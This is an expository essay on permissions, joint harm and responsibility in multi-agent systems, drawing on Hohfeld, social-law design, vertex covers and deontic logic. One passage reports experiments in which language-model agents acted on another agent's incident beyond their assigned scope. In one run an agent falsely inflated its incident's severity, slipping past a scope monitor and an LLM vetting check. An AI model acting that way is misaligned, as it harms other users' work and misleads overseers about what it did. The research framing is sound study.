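# Individual permissions and joint harm in multi-agent systems

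## Permissions, rights and interference: the terms of the question

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (people, firms or computer programs) that act in a shared environment. Whoever runs the system usually controls each agent separately, listing what it may do and blocking or punishing anything else. Suppose a company runs its website on two servers, either of which can handle all the traffic, and a separate maintenance program looks after each server. Each program is permitted to take its own server offline to install updates. The site keeps working if one program does this at noon, but it goes down if both do, even though neither has done anything it lacked permission to do.

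| | Program 2 keeps its server running | Program 2 takes its server offline |
|---|---|---|
| **Program 1 keeps its server running** | site up | site up |
| **Program 1 takes its server offline** | site up | site down |

Each of the four outcomes results from a joint action, which consists of one action by each agent (game theorists also call it a profile). An agent's permission set contains the actions it may take, and here both agents have the same two. The company wants to exclude only the joint action in the bottom right corner. A prohibited joint action is one whose outcome the designer wants to exclude or the law is meant to prevent.

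The question is whether a system is safe from harm that its agents cause together if every agent stays within its own permission set. The two servers are a counterexample, so the answer is not always yes. It is more useful to ask which systems are safe in this sense, whether a designer can find this out in advance, how often systems in use fail in this way, and who should bear the losses when they do.

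The company's permissions may simply be badly written, and the right repair may well be to let each program go offline only while the other server is up. But this makes each program's permission depend on what the other program is doing. Each program then has to check the other server, and if both check at the same instant, each finds the other server running and goes offline. Under the original permissions, each program could comply without knowing anything about the other. Whether separate permissions of that kind can exclude every prohibited joint action depends on how the permission sets combine, and the product condition makes this dependence exact.

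### Liberties and claims

In law and ethics, saying that someone has a right to do something can mean two different things, and how much protection the right gives depends on which is meant. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, distinguished the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry gives the modern definitions. A person has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim that another person do something, or refrain from it, if that person owes her a duty to do so. Hohfeld's scheme also includes powers and immunities, which concern who can change these duties and who cannot.

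A cinema with unreserved seating illustrates the difference between a liberty and a claim. Anyone with a ticket is at liberty to sit in any empty seat, since doing so breaches no duty. If two people head for the last empty seat, both are at liberty to take it, but that liberty protects neither of them from losing it to the other. The slower person has no ground for complaint, because the quicker one had no duty to hold back. If the cinema had sold numbered tickets, the person whose ticket matched the seat would also have had a claim to it, and everyone else would have had a duty to keep out of it.

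I can be free to do something while you are free to get in my way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* entry questions whether a liberty that stands alone should even be called a right, at least in law. In practice, few liberties stand alone. Some come with a claim. *The Nature of Rights* (Wenar, 2005) analyses the American right to remain silent as an arrested person's liberty not to speak combined with a claim that the police not force him to. Other liberties are protected indirectly, by what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a "protective perimeter" of duties about other matters. A pedestrian may have no specific claim to walk down a public street, but the laws against assault, harassment and false imprisonment rule out most ways of stopping her.

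The perimeter of duties around a permission does not rule out every kind of interference. When two people want the last seat in a cinema, the slower one may not drag the quicker one out of it, because that would be assault, but the quicker one breaches no duty by sitting down first. Joint harm arises in the same way, through acts that nobody had a duty to avoid. Software agents are in a weaker position than cinema-goers, because they have a perimeter only where somebody has built one.

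Wenar also distinguishes a single liberty from a pair of liberties. A single liberty exempts its holder from a duty. A sheriff chasing a suspect has no duty to leave a locked door intact, but he may also be under orders to break it down, in which case he has no choice. A pair of liberties, one to act and one not to, gives discretion, like that of a chess player who may capture a pawn or leave it. The maintenance programs have discretion, as do nearly all agents described as autonomous. A designer who grants discretion gives up control over which permitted action the agent will choose, so a set of permissions is safe only if every combination of permitted choices is safe, including combinations the designer thought unlikely.

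### Three meanings of non-interference

Several arguments about permissions conclude that the agents "do not interfere with one another". This phrase has three meanings, and the conclusion can be true in one sense but false in the other two.

In the first meaning, no agent blocks another's permitted action. Philosophers call rights compossible when people can exercise all of them, and meet all the duties that go with them, at the same time. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner required any acceptable set of rights to be compossible, and the theorems about rights that never conflict concern this meaning. Two people's liberties to take the last seat are not compossible, because only one of them can take it, though the only damage is that the other misses a film. The two programs' permissions to take a server offline are compossible, since both programs can act in the same minute without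 getting in each other's way, but the site goes down when they do. Whether agents can exercise all their permissions without conflict is therefore a separate question from whether doing so is harmless.

Under the second meaning, no agent's permitted action harms another. This is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether a system is safe. Someone can check it action by action or combination by combination and get different answers. An inspector who tested each program's going offline while the other stood idle would find no harm and pass both. Only a check of joint actions finds the outage. The product condition concerns this joint reading, as do the proofs about social laws, which are restrictions on each agent's actions, fixed in advance so that the agents do not obstruct or harm one another. By this definition, a social law may also have to secure the first meaning. Experiments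 on groups of language-model agents and observations of systems in use also bear mainly on the second meaning.

The third meaning comes from computer security, where "noninterference" is a technical term. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for systems with many users. One group does not interfere with another, with respect to certain commands, if its use of those commands has no effect on what the second group can see. Applied to confidentiality, this means that no secret input affects what an outsider sees. The computer-security proofs about combining permitted actions use this meaning. The property is demanding, but it concerns only what can be observed, so a system can satisfy it and still allow harm. Suppose each maintenance program can observe only the status of its own server. Then neither can affect what the other observes, and the definition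 is satisfied in both directions. The two programs can still take the site down, because the outage harms visitors, who are not covered by a condition on what the programs observe.

### Technical permission and delegated scope

"Every agent stayed within its permissions" is also ambiguous because "permissions" can refer to either of two boundaries. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes these boundaries, which descriptions of AI agents often conflate. An agent's technical permission covers everything the platform allows it to do, and access controls enforce it. Its delegated scope covers the work and resources that someone has assigned to it, and is enforced mostly by instruction, review and convention. In Kanchi's notation, *P* is the set of actions that the platform permits, and *D* is the subset of *P* that the agent's instructions assign to it. An agent exceeds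 its scope when it takes an action that is in *P* but outside *D* and changes the state of the system.

The two boundaries diverge because organisations grant access by role, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which can change every hour. The account behind an agent that prepares software releases may therefore be able to cancel any job in the project, even though the agent's current ticket covers only one chain of jobs. The same gap exists in human organisations. Kanchi observes that an engineer with access to the live systems who restarts another team's service unasked has caused an incident, even though nothing blocked her.

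Only delegated scope resembles a liberty in Hohfeld's sense. A technical permission is an ability, which does not determine what duties an agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spy whose clearance leaves her at liberty to enter a secret building of her own government, even while she is in a foreign prison and unable to go there. Kanchi's agents are in the opposite position, because their broad credentials enable them to act on a neighbour's work when they are not at liberty to do so.

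Kanchi's experiments suggest that the choice of boundary makes a large practical difference. In a simulated queue of security incidents, two agents each owned one incident, and both needed the same escalation slot. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 24 of 40. The other agent then missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. When Kanchi added a monitor that refused any action on a resource outside the caller's assignment, these missed deadlines fell to zero for both models. Kanchi had built the environment so that agents benefited from acting on the other agent's incident, so the rates don't indicate how often agents do this in ordinary deployments. But the results do show that an outsider who looks only at technical permissions could attribute every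 missed deadline to agents acting within their permissions, even though most of the harm came from agents exceeding their assignments.

Kanchi also argues, from how companies manage access, that organisations cannot narrow access to the level of a single task at any scale. The experiments did not test this claim. The monitor did enforce assignments one resource at a time, but it used a map of assignments that Kanchi had deliberately kept simple.

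### Joint harm and its neighbours

Joint harm is harm produced by a joint action in which every agent stayed within its permission set. Whether a case qualifies can depend on whether technical permissions or scope define that set. If program 1 had used over-broad credentials to shut down both servers itself, it would have stayed within its technical permissions but exceeded its scope. If scope defines the permission set, that is a breach, and the usual remedy of better enforcement would prevent it. Better enforcement would not have prevented the noon outage, because no agent committed a breach.

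The word "joint" also has to exclude harm that one agent does alone. Kanchi's monitor left one route to harm open. An agent could raise the severity rating of its own incident above what the facts warranted and so push the other agent out of the escalation slot. This stayed within its assignment, and the monitor let it through. So did a second safeguard that Kanchi tested, a language model that vetted each action beforehand, and in one run under that safeguard the other agent missed its deadline as a result. Kanchi concludes that enforcing scope and preventing harm are different guarantees, which is right, and which matters for anyone who would take a clean access log as evidence of safety. The case is still no example of joint harm, because one agent's false report did the damage while the other agent merely stood in the queue. (A designer could also outlaw it by redrawing that agent's permission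 alone, so that it covered accurate ratings only. No such redrawing of "may take its own server offline" captures what went wrong at noon without mentioning the other server.)

A single agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each pass inspection. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents whose tool calls all pass an individual check but together break a policy that covers the whole task. This closely resembles joint harm, because in both cases the whole can be unacceptable even though each part was approved. But a supervisor who watches a single agent for long enough sees all of its actions, while with several agents there may be nobody who sees all the parts.

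Harm is joint if no agent's action would have been enough to cause it by itself, with the others doing nothing out of the ordinary. This test is better than asking whether the harm would have happened without a given agent's action. That question works for two servers, where removing either program's action would have prevented the harm, but it fails with larger numbers. If a thousand programs each send a modest number of queries to one database and the database collapses, it would have collapsed without any particular one of them.

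Agents can do joint harm without planning it. They collude only if they agreed to act as they did, or at least coordinated on purpose. The two maintenance programs could bring the site down through collusion or by accident, and the joint action and the permissions would be the same in either case. The remedies differ, because an investigator can look for messages between colluding agents but would find none between two programs that simply follow the same sensible schedule. Much of the public worry about groups of AI agents concerns collusion, but evidence about collusion is only partly evidence about joint harm, since colluding agents may also break their permissions, and agents that have never communicated can do joint harm. Kanchi's study does not help to separate collusion from joint harm. It had only two agents in each run, and it leaves open what happens when two combine against a third.

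The last term, externality, comes from economics and means a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the agent who chose it. A single agent can create an externality, and many externalities call for no remedy. Someone who takes the last seat, for example, imposes a cost on the person who wanted it, but few people would want a rule against that. Joint harm raises the further problem of how to divide the cost. The visitors who could not reach the site bore a loss caused by two actions, neither of which would have harmed them alone. Charging each program for the damage its action would have done alone would therefore collect nothing, while charging each for the damage that would have been avoided if it had not acted would collect the full cost of the outage twice.

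## The condition under which separate permissions exclude joint harm

For agents that each act once and at the same moment, there is an exact test of whether separate permissions exclude a prohibited joint action. Number the agents from 1 to *n*. Let *A*ᵢ stand for the actions open to agent *i*, *P*ᵢ for its permission set, which contains some or all of them, and *F* for the set of prohibited joint actions. The product *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ is the set of all joint actions in which every agent's action comes from its own permission set. The permissions exclude every prohibited joint action exactly when no member of the product lies in *F*:

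(*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ) ∩ *F* = ∅

This is the product condition, and its proof is short. If all the agents comply, their joint action is in the product, so it can't be prohibited when the product and *F* share no member. If they do share a member, each agent can do its part of that joint action while staying within its permission set. If they all do so, the harm occurs even though every agent complies. For the two maintenance programs, the product contains all four joint actions, including the one that takes both servers offline, so the condition fails.

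The condition cannot be used to judge a single agent's permission set, because the same set can be safe beside one neighbour and unsafe beside another. Shrinking a permission set never breaks the condition, because it only removes joint actions from the product, but enlarging one can break it. A company that checks its agents' technical permissions therefore also covers any narrower delegated scopes within them, whereas checking only the scopes does not cover the wider technical permissions. If one agent's permission set is empty, the product is empty too, and the condition holds only because that agent has no way to comply. A designer therefore needs to require separately that every agent has at least one permitted action.

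### Why a product can fit a safe set badly

The company with two servers wants to exclude one joint action and keep the other three, but no pair of permission sets does this. If it forbids program 1 from going offline, it keeps two of the three safe joint actions, but server 1 never gets its updates. If it forbids program 2 instead, it also keeps two, but server 2 never gets its updates. If it forbids both, it keeps only the joint action in which neither program goes offline.

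*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. A cautious designer might permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. That rule allows each agent only 0, which excludes (1, 0), the pair with the highest reward in the example. What the paper calls a contract makes this pair available again. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 may choose freely. The resulting permissions still form a product and still exclude the safe pair (0, 1), but the designer can now choose which safe joint actions to give up.

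A product contains every mixture of its members. If it contains "program 1 offline, program 2 running" and "program 1 running, program 2 offline", it also contains "program 1 offline, program 2 offline", which is the outage. A set of safe joint actions is a product only if all such mixtures are safe. When safety requires the agents to do different things, or to do the same thing, some mixtures are usually unsafe.

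The loss of safe joint actions can be much larger than in the server example. Suppose two rescue teams each pick one of 100 radio channels, and a call for help goes unheard unless they pick the same one. Of the 10,000 joint actions, 100 are safe. If either team may use more than one channel, some permitted combination is a mismatch, so separate permissions that rule out every mismatch can allow only one of the 100 safe joint actions.

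### Three factories and a river

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives an example with three agents, factories *a*, *b* and *c*, which must each dump the same pollutant into a river once every three days. The river can absorb the waste of two factories in a day, but if all three dump on the same day, the fish die. Each factory chooses one of three days, so there are 27 possible schedules. Three are harmful, one for each day on which all the factories could dump together, and the other 24 are safe.

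Shi and Naumov define a law as a list of banned actions, with all other actions permitted. They call a law useful if no prohibited outcome can occur when everyone obeys it, a term they take from Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz's work on social laws. A useful law therefore makes the product condition true. The table shows the laws Shi and Naumov consider, with counts calculated from those laws rather than taken from the paper.

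| Law | Days open to *a* | Days open to *b* | Days open to *c* | Lawful schedules | Harmful lawful schedules | Safe schedules kept, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 27 | 3 | 24 |
| L3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| L2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| L1 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| L0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

L0 and L1 are useful, but L2 and L3 are not. L0 gives each factory its own day, which is stricter than necessary. L1 bans *a* from dumping on day 1, *b* on day 2 and *c* on day 3, so at most two factories can lawfully dump on any day. L1 is also minimal, because dropping any of its bans would let all three factories dump on the day that ban covered.

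Separate permissions that exclude every harmful schedule can allow at most eight schedules, as many as L1 allows. To exclude the harmful schedule on day 1, the law must ban at least one factory from dumping that day, and the same goes for days 2 and 3. It therefore needs at least three bans, which leave at most six of the nine factory-days permitted. The number of lawful schedules is found by multiplying together the number of days left to each factory, and three whole numbers that add up to six or less have a product of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

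The factories' minimum loss is therefore 16 of the 24 safe schedules. For example, L1 excludes the schedule in which *a* dumps on day 1, *b* on day 2 and *c* on day 3. No schedule is easier on the river, because no two factories dump on the same day, yet all three factories break the law. A shared cap of two factories a day would keep all 24 safe schedules, but whether a factory may dump would then depend on what the others have already done.

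L1 also depends on there being only three factories. If a fourth opens upstream with no bans, it can dump on day 1 along with the two that are already allowed to, and the fish die even though every factory complies. The permission sets of the original three have not changed.

### Finding the fewest bans

A good law for three factories is easy to find by hand. For larger systems, Shi and Naumov start from a lemma that restates the product condition in terms of bans. A law is useful if and only if it bans at least one action in every prohibited joint action. If a prohibited joint action contains no banned action, the agents can carry it out lawfully; otherwise, at least one agent must break the law to complete it.

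This turns the design of a law into a known problem about hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join any number of points instead of just two. Each action is a point, and each prohibited joint action is an edge joining the actions that make it up. The river example has nine points, one for each factory on each day, and three edges, one for each day. A vertex cover is a set of points that contains at least one point from every edge. By the lemma, the useful laws are exactly the vertex covers.

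Shi and Naumov prove that the translation also works in the other direction. Given any hypergraph, they build a game in which each edge becomes a prohibited joint action, so a method that found the smallest useful law in every game would also find the smallest vertex cover of every hypergraph. That problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve all cases of it in a time that grows reasonably with their size. But an algorithm can quickly check whether an existing law is useful and whether any single ban in it is superfluous.

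A law with no superfluous bans can still be far larger than the smallest law that would work. Suppose one agent may run a pump while another may open any one of five valves, and running the pump with any valve open causes a flood. A law that bans opening each of the five valves is useful, and it needs all five bans as long as the pump may run. But a single ban on running the pump would also prevent the flood.

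Because the smallest useful law may be too hard to find, Shi and Naumov consider efficient algorithms that approximate it. These can find a useful law with at most *n* times as many bans, where *n* is the number of agents. One simple method finds a prohibited joint action that contains no banned action, bans every action in it, and repeats until no such joint action is left. The joint actions it picks have no actions in common, so even the smallest law needs a separate ban for each of them, and the method adds at most *n* bans per joint action. Shi and Naumov also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better factor if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption in complexity theory, is true.

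The guarantee still allows a law that leaves the factories with no lawful schedule. In the river example, the simple method bans all nine actions, which is within the guarantee because it is three times the minimum of three. Shi and Naumov's own procedure avoids this outcome by starting from an existing useful law and removing bans, so whatever the old law permitted stays permitted. If the government starts from L0, every factory keeps at least one day.

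Their objective is also open to question, because the number of bans is a poor measure of lost freedom. There are 27 useful laws for the river with exactly three bans, since the designer can ban any of the three factories on each day. By the same arithmetic as before, six of these laws ban each factory once and leave eight schedules. Another eighteen ban one factory twice and a second factory once, leaving six. The remaining three ban one factory on all three days and leave none, so that factory cannot comply if it has to dump. Under Shi and Naumov's criterion, all 27 are equally good. They point out that the algorithms can handle bans of unequal weight, but giving each ban a fixed weight doesn't solve this problem. Banning a factory from a second day restricts it more than banning it from the first, because it has fewer days left.

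The size of the input is another practical limit. An algorithm that is efficient relative to the size of a list of prohibited joint actions still needs the list, and somebody has to know which joint actions are harmful to compile it. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

### When a rule must treat agents alike

In the river example, the law can ban factory *a* from dumping on day 1 but let *b* dump that day, because each factory's dumping counts as a different action. Shi and Naumov's general definition is stricter because a law bans actions by name. If two agents share an action, the law bans it for both or for neither, which Shi and Naumov regard as building fairness into the model.

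An even-handed law can leave agents with no permitted actions. In a version of the game called matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and the prohibited outcomes are the two in which the coins match. An even-handed law must ban heads for both agents to exclude a pair of heads, and tails for both to exclude a pair of tails, so a law that excludes both outcomes must ban every move. The two-server example is milder because the only even-handed remedy is to ban both servers from going offline, which still means that neither ever gets an update.

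A law that distinguishes between the agents avoids this by banning heads for one and tails for the other. Shi and Naumov compare this to a traffic light, which stops traffic on one road while traffic on the other moves. But then two agents in the same position have different permissions. A traffic light reduces this inequality by alternating which road it stops, but a law for agents that act only once can't alternate.

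### Responsibility when everyone complied

A useful law excludes many safe joint actions along with a few harmful ones. Shi and Naumov also study a weaker kind of law, which they call gap-free. Harm can still occur under a gap-free law, but there is never a responsibility gap, meaning a prohibited outcome for which no agent is responsible.

An agent can be responsible in two ways. It is legally responsible if its action broke the law. When nobody broke the law, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it had a safe action, meaning a lawful action that would have prevented every prohibited outcome as long as the others obeyed the law. A law is therefore gap-free if it is useful or leaves at least one agent with a safe action.

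L3 meets this standard with one ban, on factory *a* dumping on day 1. If all three factories dump on day 1, *a* has broken the law and is legally responsible, and the other two are not responsible at all. If all three dump on day 2, nobody has broken the law. But *b* could have dumped on day 1, when *a* may not, and the fish would have lived whatever *c* did. The same is true of *c*, so both are counterfactually responsible. Factory *a* is not, because the others might both have picked whichever lawful day it chose. The same holds if all three dump on day 3.

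With no bans, no factory has a safe action. Suppose all three then dump on day 1. Any one of them would have saved the fish by choosing another day, but none could have known this, since the other two might have chosen that other day as well. Shi and Naumov's test is met only if an agent could have guaranteed prevention, which is a stricter condition than that a different choice would have happened to prevent the harm.

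Applied strictly, the test makes more factories responsible than the paper's discussion suggests. L2 bans *a* from dumping on day 1 and *b* from dumping on day 2, so a lawful disaster can happen only on day 3. The paper names *c* as the responsible factory because it could have dumped on day 1 or day 2. But *a* could also have dumped on day 2, when *b* may not, and *b* could have dumped on day 1, when *a* may not, so all three are responsible by the paper's own definition.

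When several agents are responsible, each can blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any mechanism for collective decisions that never spreads responsibility over several agents must always put one agent in a position to settle the decision alone. The paper calls such a mechanism an elected dictatorship.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, arrive at the same kind of mechanism by starting from the opposite problem, that nobody may be responsible. They study yes-or-no decisions made over several steps. When every agent can see what has happened so far, every possible outcome has at least one responsible agent if and only if the mechanism is an elected dictatorship. One of their examples is the rule for launching American Minuteman missiles, under which the President must give the order and two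 officers must then turn their keys together. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President gives no order, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched, because the President could not have ensured that both officers would turn their keys.

L3 has no dictator but is still gap-free, because Shi and Naumov require someone to be responsible only for prohibited outcomes. Someone must be responsible if the fish die, but not if they live. This standard is more relevant for a designer concerned only with harm, and it is much easier to meet.

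The gap-free condition is so easy to meet that permissions can satisfy it without protecting against joint harm at all. In the two-server example, each program always has a safe action, which is to leave its server running. With no bans, the site still goes down at noon, but both programs are counterfactually responsible for the outage, so the permissions count as gap-free.

Naumov and Tao also argue that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it, a condition that matters when agents have private information. In one of their examples, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws without being able to tell them apart. Drawing the other straw would have changed the result, but it makes little sense to blame Bob for that, because he did not know which straw was which. The same reasoning applies to factory *b* under L3. Dumping on day 1 is safe only because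 *a* may not dump then, so *b* knows that it has a safe action only if it knows about *a*'s ban. If agents cannot see one another's permissions, a law can be formally gap-free even though no agent that complied is fairly to blame.

### Agents that are safe apart and unsafe together

The same point applies to capabilities that AI agents pool. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. In his example with three capabilities, the only rule is that whoever has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can obtain the forbidden *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ and an agent with only *u*₂ are each safe alone, but together they can obtain *f*.

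Spera says that the mathematics is not new, and claims novelty for applying it to systems of AI agents. Logicians and computer scientists already knew that safe sets can combine into unsafe ones, and security specialists have long studied attacks that combine harmless-looking privileges. Spera has a commercial interest in the application, since he works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper's first page declares a provisional patent on its methods. The theorem is sound, but his own example contradicts a result he builds on it, that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. Starting from nothing, *u*₁ and *u*₂ each add one capability on their own but add three together.

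His criterion for larger groups is more useful. A group is unsafe if and only if its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, which is a set of capabilities that gives access to something forbidden but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. A designer who has a list of these sets can quickly check a new group against it, but compiling the list is hard, as it is with prohibited joint actions.

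Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no test applied to one agent at a time can pass exactly those pairs of agents that are safe together.

### What the one-shot model leaves out

The product condition is exact if the agents act once, the situation is known, the results of their actions are certain, and the agents comply. Any of these assumptions can fail.

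Time is the easiest to add back to the model, at least in principle, because an action can stand for a whole plan, as "dump on day 2" already does. The product condition then applies to plans. But an agent with three choices at each of ten steps has 59,049 plans, even if its choices don't depend on what it observes along the way. Adalat and colleagues instead let each agent's permitted actions change with the state of the environment, and they require safety over the whole run. The permissions still form a product at each state, but the designer can use different products at different times, so that program 1 can act on Monday and program 2 on Tuesday.

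Hidden facts can change which joint actions are harmful. Suppose that in a drought the river can absorb only one factory's waste a day, and nobody knows whether there is a drought. Only two of the eight schedules that L1 permits give each factory its own day. The other six put two factories on the same day, which would kill the fish in a drought. L0 remains safe. It keeps only one of the 24 schedules that are safe in normal conditions, which looked needlessly strict, but in a drought no useful law can keep more than one. A designer who is unsure of the conditions has to exclude every joint action that would be harmful in any of them, which means permitting less.

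When outcomes depend on chance, a joint action may be neither clearly safe nor clearly prohibited. Suppose each server has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during the maintenance hour, independently of the other. The chance that the site goes down is 1 in 10,000 with both servers running and 1 in 100 with one offline for updates. Neither joint action is strictly safe, so the company has to decide how much risk to accept before it can say what belongs in *F*. Adalat and colleagues take the strictest view and count a joint policy as unsafe if it could produce any unsafe run, however improbable. By that standard, no permissions for these servers would be safe.

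The counts in the river table are not probabilities either. Two of the 18 lawful schedules under L3 are harmful, but this doesn't make the risk one in nine. If day 2 is the cheapest day for every factory, they may all choose it in every cycle.

Whether either kind of law prevents harm depends on incentives, which Shi and Naumov explicitly set aside. A useful law prevents harm only if the agents obey it, and factory *a* may prefer a fine to an idle day. A gap-free law depends on incentives even when every agent obeys it. Suppose that under L3 both *b* and *c* would have to pay overtime to dump on day 1. Only one of them needs to do so to save the fish, and each would prefer that the other did. If both wait until day 2 and *a* dumps then too, the fish die, and both *b* and *c* are responsible. Whether the prospect of being held responsible would have changed either factory's decision depends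 on the consequences of being responsible, and this model includes none.

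## Individual permission and group permission in logic and ethics

The product condition starts from a finished list of the actions open to each agent, but people who write rules rarely supply one. They write something like "you may update the server as long as the site stays up", and somebody then has to work out which actions this covers when the site also depends on other agents. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, studies what such sentences mean and what follows from them. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951.

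### Silence, grants and two readings of "may"

An agent has weak permission to do something if no rule forbids it, and explicit permission if some rule permits it. If a company's rules never mention taking a server offline during a sale, a maintenance program has weak permission to do so but no explicit permission. Weak permission corresponds to Hohfeld's liberty. Unlike weak permission, explicit permission constrains later rules. The company can ban something its rules never mentioned without contradicting itself, but a ban on something it has explicitly permitted would conflict with the existing rule.

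The choice between them matters when agents gain new abilities, since enlarging a permission set can break the product condition. If agents may do whatever no rule forbids, every new tool enlarges a permission set immediately, before anyone has checked the new joint actions. If agents may do only what a rule grants, the set stays the same until somebody extends it. Requiring grants doesn't help when the grants together allow harm, as the two maintenance programs' grants did.

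Logicians usually define permission through what is possible within the rules. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) sets out two versions. In the weak version, a state of affairs is permissible if it can hold while everyone follows the rules. The company can then say, without contradiction, that server 1 may be offline, that server 2 may be offline, and that they may not both be offline, because permission for each of two things does not imply permission for both together. The company can use this logic to describe what it wants, but not to instruct either program, because the logic concerns states of the system and leaves out who brings them about.

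Weak permission also fits ordinary speech badly. If a child may eat an apple, it follows that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol, because eating the apple is enough to make the "or" true. This is Ross's paradox. In ordinary speech, "you may have an apple or a banana" offers a free choice between the two. Strong permission captures this by requiring every way of doing the permitted thing to be within the rules. (Some writers instead use "strong permission" to mean an explicit grant.) But strong permission can permit too much. Taking server 1 offline while server 2 is down is one way of taking server 1 offline, so a strong permission to take server 1 offline also permits causing an outage.

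### Shi's four permissions

Qi Shi, who also co-wrote the study of the three factories and the river, adds agents to this picture. In Shi's example, a city is getting a large new factory, and a small factory upstream already dumps up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day. The fish die if the two together dump more than 100 grams. The city tells the new factory that it may dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed".

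If the large factory dumps 20 grams, the fish live whatever the small one does, so in Shi's terms this action ensures their survival. If it dumps 60 grams, the fish live only if the small factory dumps 40 or less, so this action merely admits of their survival. Combining these two kinds of agency with the strong and weak readings gives four kinds of permission. The weak ones make most sense when something else, such as a contract, already limits what the factory may do.

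| | Amounts that ensure the fish live | Amounts that admit of the fish living |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong: the factory may dump every such amount** | every amount up to 40 g | every amount up to 100 g |
| **Weak: the factory may dump at least one such amount** | true if a contract requires at least 30 g, since 35 g satisfies it | true even if the contract requires at least 50 g, since 60 g satisfies it |

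Without the small factory, ensuring and admitting would coincide, and the city's sentence would allow the large factory to dump up to 100 grams on either reading. With the small factory, the two readings differ for amounts between 40 and 100 grams. On the admitting reading, the large factory can dump 80 grams and comply, but the fish die if the small one dumps 30 that day. The ensuring reading prevents this by limiting the large factory to 40 grams, even on days when the small one dumps nothing.

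The ensuring reading is safe if it permits only actions that ensure the fish survive, but Shi's formal definition leaves out the "only". Formally, a strong permission to ensure survival means that the factory may take every action that ensures it. This remains true if the factory may also dump 500 grams. Shi's informal account treats the regulation as a ceiling, in effect reading it as "only such amounts". The formula that protects the fish is the denial of a weak permission, which means that the factory has no permitted action under which the fish could die. A single agent under that restriction is enough to exclude the harm, whatever the others do.

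"However the others behave" includes breaking the law, so ensuring demands more than the safe actions that Shi and Naumov use to define gap-free laws, which have to work only if the other agents obey. Ensuring also demands more than the product condition. Under the law that bans each of the three river factories from dumping on a different day, no disaster can happen if all three comply. But no factory ensures this by its own compliance, because the other two could break the law and dump on whichever day it chose.

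Shi proves that none of the four permissions is definable through the other three, so a language that lacks any one of them is less expressive than the full language. By contrast, ensuring and admitting are definable through each other when permission is not involved, since an action ensures that the fish live exactly when it does not admit of their dying. Shi's result requires at least two agents, or one agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes. For a single agent whose actions have certain outcomes, ensuring and admitting are the same, and only the difference between weak and strong permission remains.

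Shi's algorithm checks whether a formula of this kind holds in a given system in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system. That size includes every transition from a state under every joint action, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so the check can still take a long time when there are many agents.

Even with all four permissions, a description of each agent can fail to show whether the group is safe. Suppose the two rescue teams, which must pick the same radio channel, have only two channels to choose from. If the rules allow each team only channel 1, the call for help gets through. If they allow one team only channel 1 and the other only channel 2, the call goes unheard. In both cases, each team has one permitted channel and one forbidden channel, and each channel is compatible with both outcomes and ensures neither.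 All four of Shi's permissions are therefore the same in both cases, for each team and for either outcome, although the first set of rules guarantees success and the second guarantees failure. To tell the cases apart, the description would also have to record which channel each team used.

### Seeing to it, alone and together

STIT logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", gives a precise way to extend claims about individual action to groups. An agent sees to it that something is the case if its action guarantees this whatever the others do, which is what Shi means by ensuring. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, apply the same definition to groups and treat a group's action as the combination of its members' actions. When both maintenance programs go offline, the pair sees to it that the site is down, but neither program does so alone,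 because the other could have kept its server running.

They adapt a test from the philosopher John Horty to determine which actions are permissible. In *Group Oughts*, a chapter of *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), Horty extends to groups an account of what a single agent ought to do. An action is permissible if no other action dominates it. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses gambling to explain the test's appeal. The best possible outcome may be to gamble and win, but that does not oblige anyone to gamble, since a gambler who loses does worse than someone who refrained.

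The table below adapts one of Tamminga and Hindriks's examples, in which Angela and Bob see a man drowning. They can save him if both swim out or if both use a motorised dinghy, but not if one swims and the other takes the dinghy. In the original, the two rescues are equally good. Here the rescue takes longer if they swim, and the man survives with injuries.

| | Bob uses the boat | Bob swims |
|---|---|---|
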